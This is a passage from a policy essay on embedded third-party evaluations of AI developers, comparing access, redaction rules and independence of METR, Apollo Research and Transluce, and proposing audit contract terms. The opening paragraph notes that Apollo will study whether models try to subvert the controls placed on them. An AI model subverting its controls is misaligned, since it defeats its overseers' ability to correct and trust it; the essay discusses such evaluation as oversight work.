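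The other two, Apollo Research and Transluce, have published more of their terms. Apollo is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the controls on them, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). Transluce will spend six weeks reviewing OpenAI's own alignment tests, and *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's.

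| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Access | Internal tools and open conversation with staff | Selected models, training records and monitoring systems, and some researchers | A handful of models with raw reasoning, selected tests and safety documents |
| What the company can keep out of the report | Information in narrow categories, under the October terms | Confidential information, including evidence, but not a finding merely because it is unfavourable | Non-public information, and all results on models that OpenAI uses only internally |
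| What the assessor can tell readers | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | How redactions affected its conclusions | Which requests OpenAI declined, and how restrictions affected its conclusions |

OpenAI can also ask assessors to delay publication, and the protocols listed in its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* include "responsible disclosure periods". A short delay makes sense if a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but is harder to justify for a finding about who approved a release.

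Two of OpenAI's restrictions could keep important findings from the public. Apollo can't publish what it learns from conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Auditors interview employees partly to learn what isn't in the documents, so this rule could suppress the most useful answers, although Apollo may report that OpenAI refused to confirm something. OpenAI also bans publishing results about internal models, and Apollo thinks some of the most severe risks arise at that stage of development. Transluce will give its full findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than giving them only to managers, but the committee is still part of OpenAI's governance.

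### Independence without payment

METR took no payment from Anthropic for its assessment, and Transluce is taking none from OpenAI, although the companies cover the computing. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest in the Gujarat system, but the developers still choose their assessors and can decline to invite them back. An evaluator whose reputation depends on seeing unreleased models may fear losing access as much as an ordinary auditor fears losing a fee.

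Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because Anthropic can revoke METR's authority, METR has too few staff, and the two are socially close. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that accountants with such ties would have to withdraw. METR publicized the extent of Anthropic's redactions, which counts against the idea that it simply protects the company. But one candid report can't show what METR would do if it expected a finding to end the arrangement, and the supply-chain study suggests that auditors report less when they return to a familiar site.

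In September 2026, more than 100 people signed *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter from the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of evaluation organizations. The signatories ask that AI companies not own or govern their evaluators or do other significant business with them, and that no payment depend on the findings. They also ask that evaluators keep editorial control and disclose conflicts of interest. The forum also has a longer standard, AEF-1, which sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations. Transluce will use AEF-1 to document the conditions of its work at OpenAI, so readers will be able to compare them with a published list.

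*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) argues that AEF-1 leaves several gaps. Its employment check misses people who recently worked for the developer, consulted for it or have a job offer from it. It requires disclosure when a competitor owns an evaluator but doesn't expressly forbid a competitor from controlling one. Its rules on family and friends are lenient, and it lets donors hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Bak-Coleman illustrates these gaps with a hypothetical evaluator who co-founded the developer with his sister and gave her his shares when he left. Their father invested in the company, and his charity funds the evaluator. During the evaluation, the sister offers her brother a job at four times his salary.

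Longer lists of what evaluators must disclose and what disqualifies them would easily close most of these gaps. The hope of future access is harder to address because it can influence evaluators who have no contract or shares. OpenAI's protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods, but neither can remove an evaluator's desire to be invited back.

Changing who pays auditors would only partly help. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that AI companies pay into a common fund, started by their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a clearing house that would handle both accreditation and funding. A common fund resembles Gujarat's central pool, but Gujarat also stopped plants from choosing their auditors and repeated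 a fifth of the readings. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts of the Gujarat reform depend on each other. If clients still choose their auditors, auditors benefit from a reputation for leniency even when someone else pays them.

### A skilled auditor against a well-placed one

A simple calculation with illustrative numbers shows how access limits what skill can achieve. Suppose a developer has 20 serious faults. Anyone could find 8 of them by querying the released model. Finding another 6 requires access to the model's internals, and finding the last 6 requires access to documents or conversations with staff. A skilled auditor finds 80 percent of the faults within reach, and an average one finds 50 percent.

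| Expected faults found | Outside access (8 within reach) | Model internals (14 within reach) | Staff-like access (20 within reach) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average auditor | 4.0 | 7.0 | 10.0 |
| Skilled auditor | 6.4 | 11.2 | 16.0 |

The average auditor with staff-like access finds 10 faults, while the skilled auditor with outside access finds 6.4. With training, an auditor finds 6 more faults given staff-like access but only 2.4 more given outside access, so a regulator that wins better access for auditors also has more reason to train them.

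The skilled outsider would find more faults than the average auditor if 13 or more of the 20 were visible from outside. The calculation also assumes that the average auditor can cope with much more material. If reading thousands of internal documents left her so little time that her detection rate fell to 30 percent, she would find only 6 faults and lose her advantage. Irene Solaiman, policy chief of the AI company Hugging Face, made a similar point about METR's arrangement, saying that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

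Redactions reduce what the public learns. If the skilled auditor finds 16 faults from inside but the developer removes half of them from her report, readers learn about 8. They would learn more from the average auditor if she could publish all 10 faults she found. The developer can still repair the faults it keeps secret, but nobody outside can check that it did.

### Terms to put beside a competency framework

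A competency framework can teach auditors what each level of access allows them to conclude. An exam could give candidates a file without the minutes of the release decision and fail those who still give an opinion on it. The framework can also require auditors to list refused requests and to know the rules on conflicts of interest. But it can't make a developer hand over the minutes, and it can't protect an auditor who reports that they are missing. The contract or the law has to do that, with terms such as these:

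- A regulator draws the auditor at random from the qualified firms without a conflict of interest. The appointment lasts three years, so that the developer can't replace the firm after one bad report, and then another firm takes over.
- Developers pay a flat fee into a common pool, and the regulator has a second team repeat about a fifth of the work.
- The contract lists the access that the auditor needs for each claim. If the developer refuses part of it, the auditor says so and limits the opinion accordingly.
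- The developer can redact only categories fixed in advance, and the regulator gets the full report. A delay has a fixed limit and needs a security reason.
- Auditors disclose past jobs, current job offers, family ties and their donors' stakes in AI companies. They can't work for the developer until at least a year after the audit.

The British consortium's planned requirements on the information that assurance providers need from clients could supply a first draft of the access list.

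A shortage of experts is probably a more serious obstacle than money. If an audit cost $2 million, repeating a fifth of it would bring the total to about $2.4 million, less than half of one percent of revenue for a developer at Illinois's $500 million threshold. Many people who know how developers train their models learned it by working for one, so barring all former employees would exclude much of the field. Barring people only from auditing a company they worked for in the past two years would exclude far fewer. Wide access also increases the risk that secrets leak, which is a good reason to let only part of the audit team read the most sensitive material, on the developer's premises.

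Illinois's law has each developer hire its own auditor, so choosing auditors by random draw would probably require an amendment. A simpler first step would be to require every published summary to list who chose the auditor, what the auditor was allowed to see, which requests the developer refused and how much of the report the developer removed.
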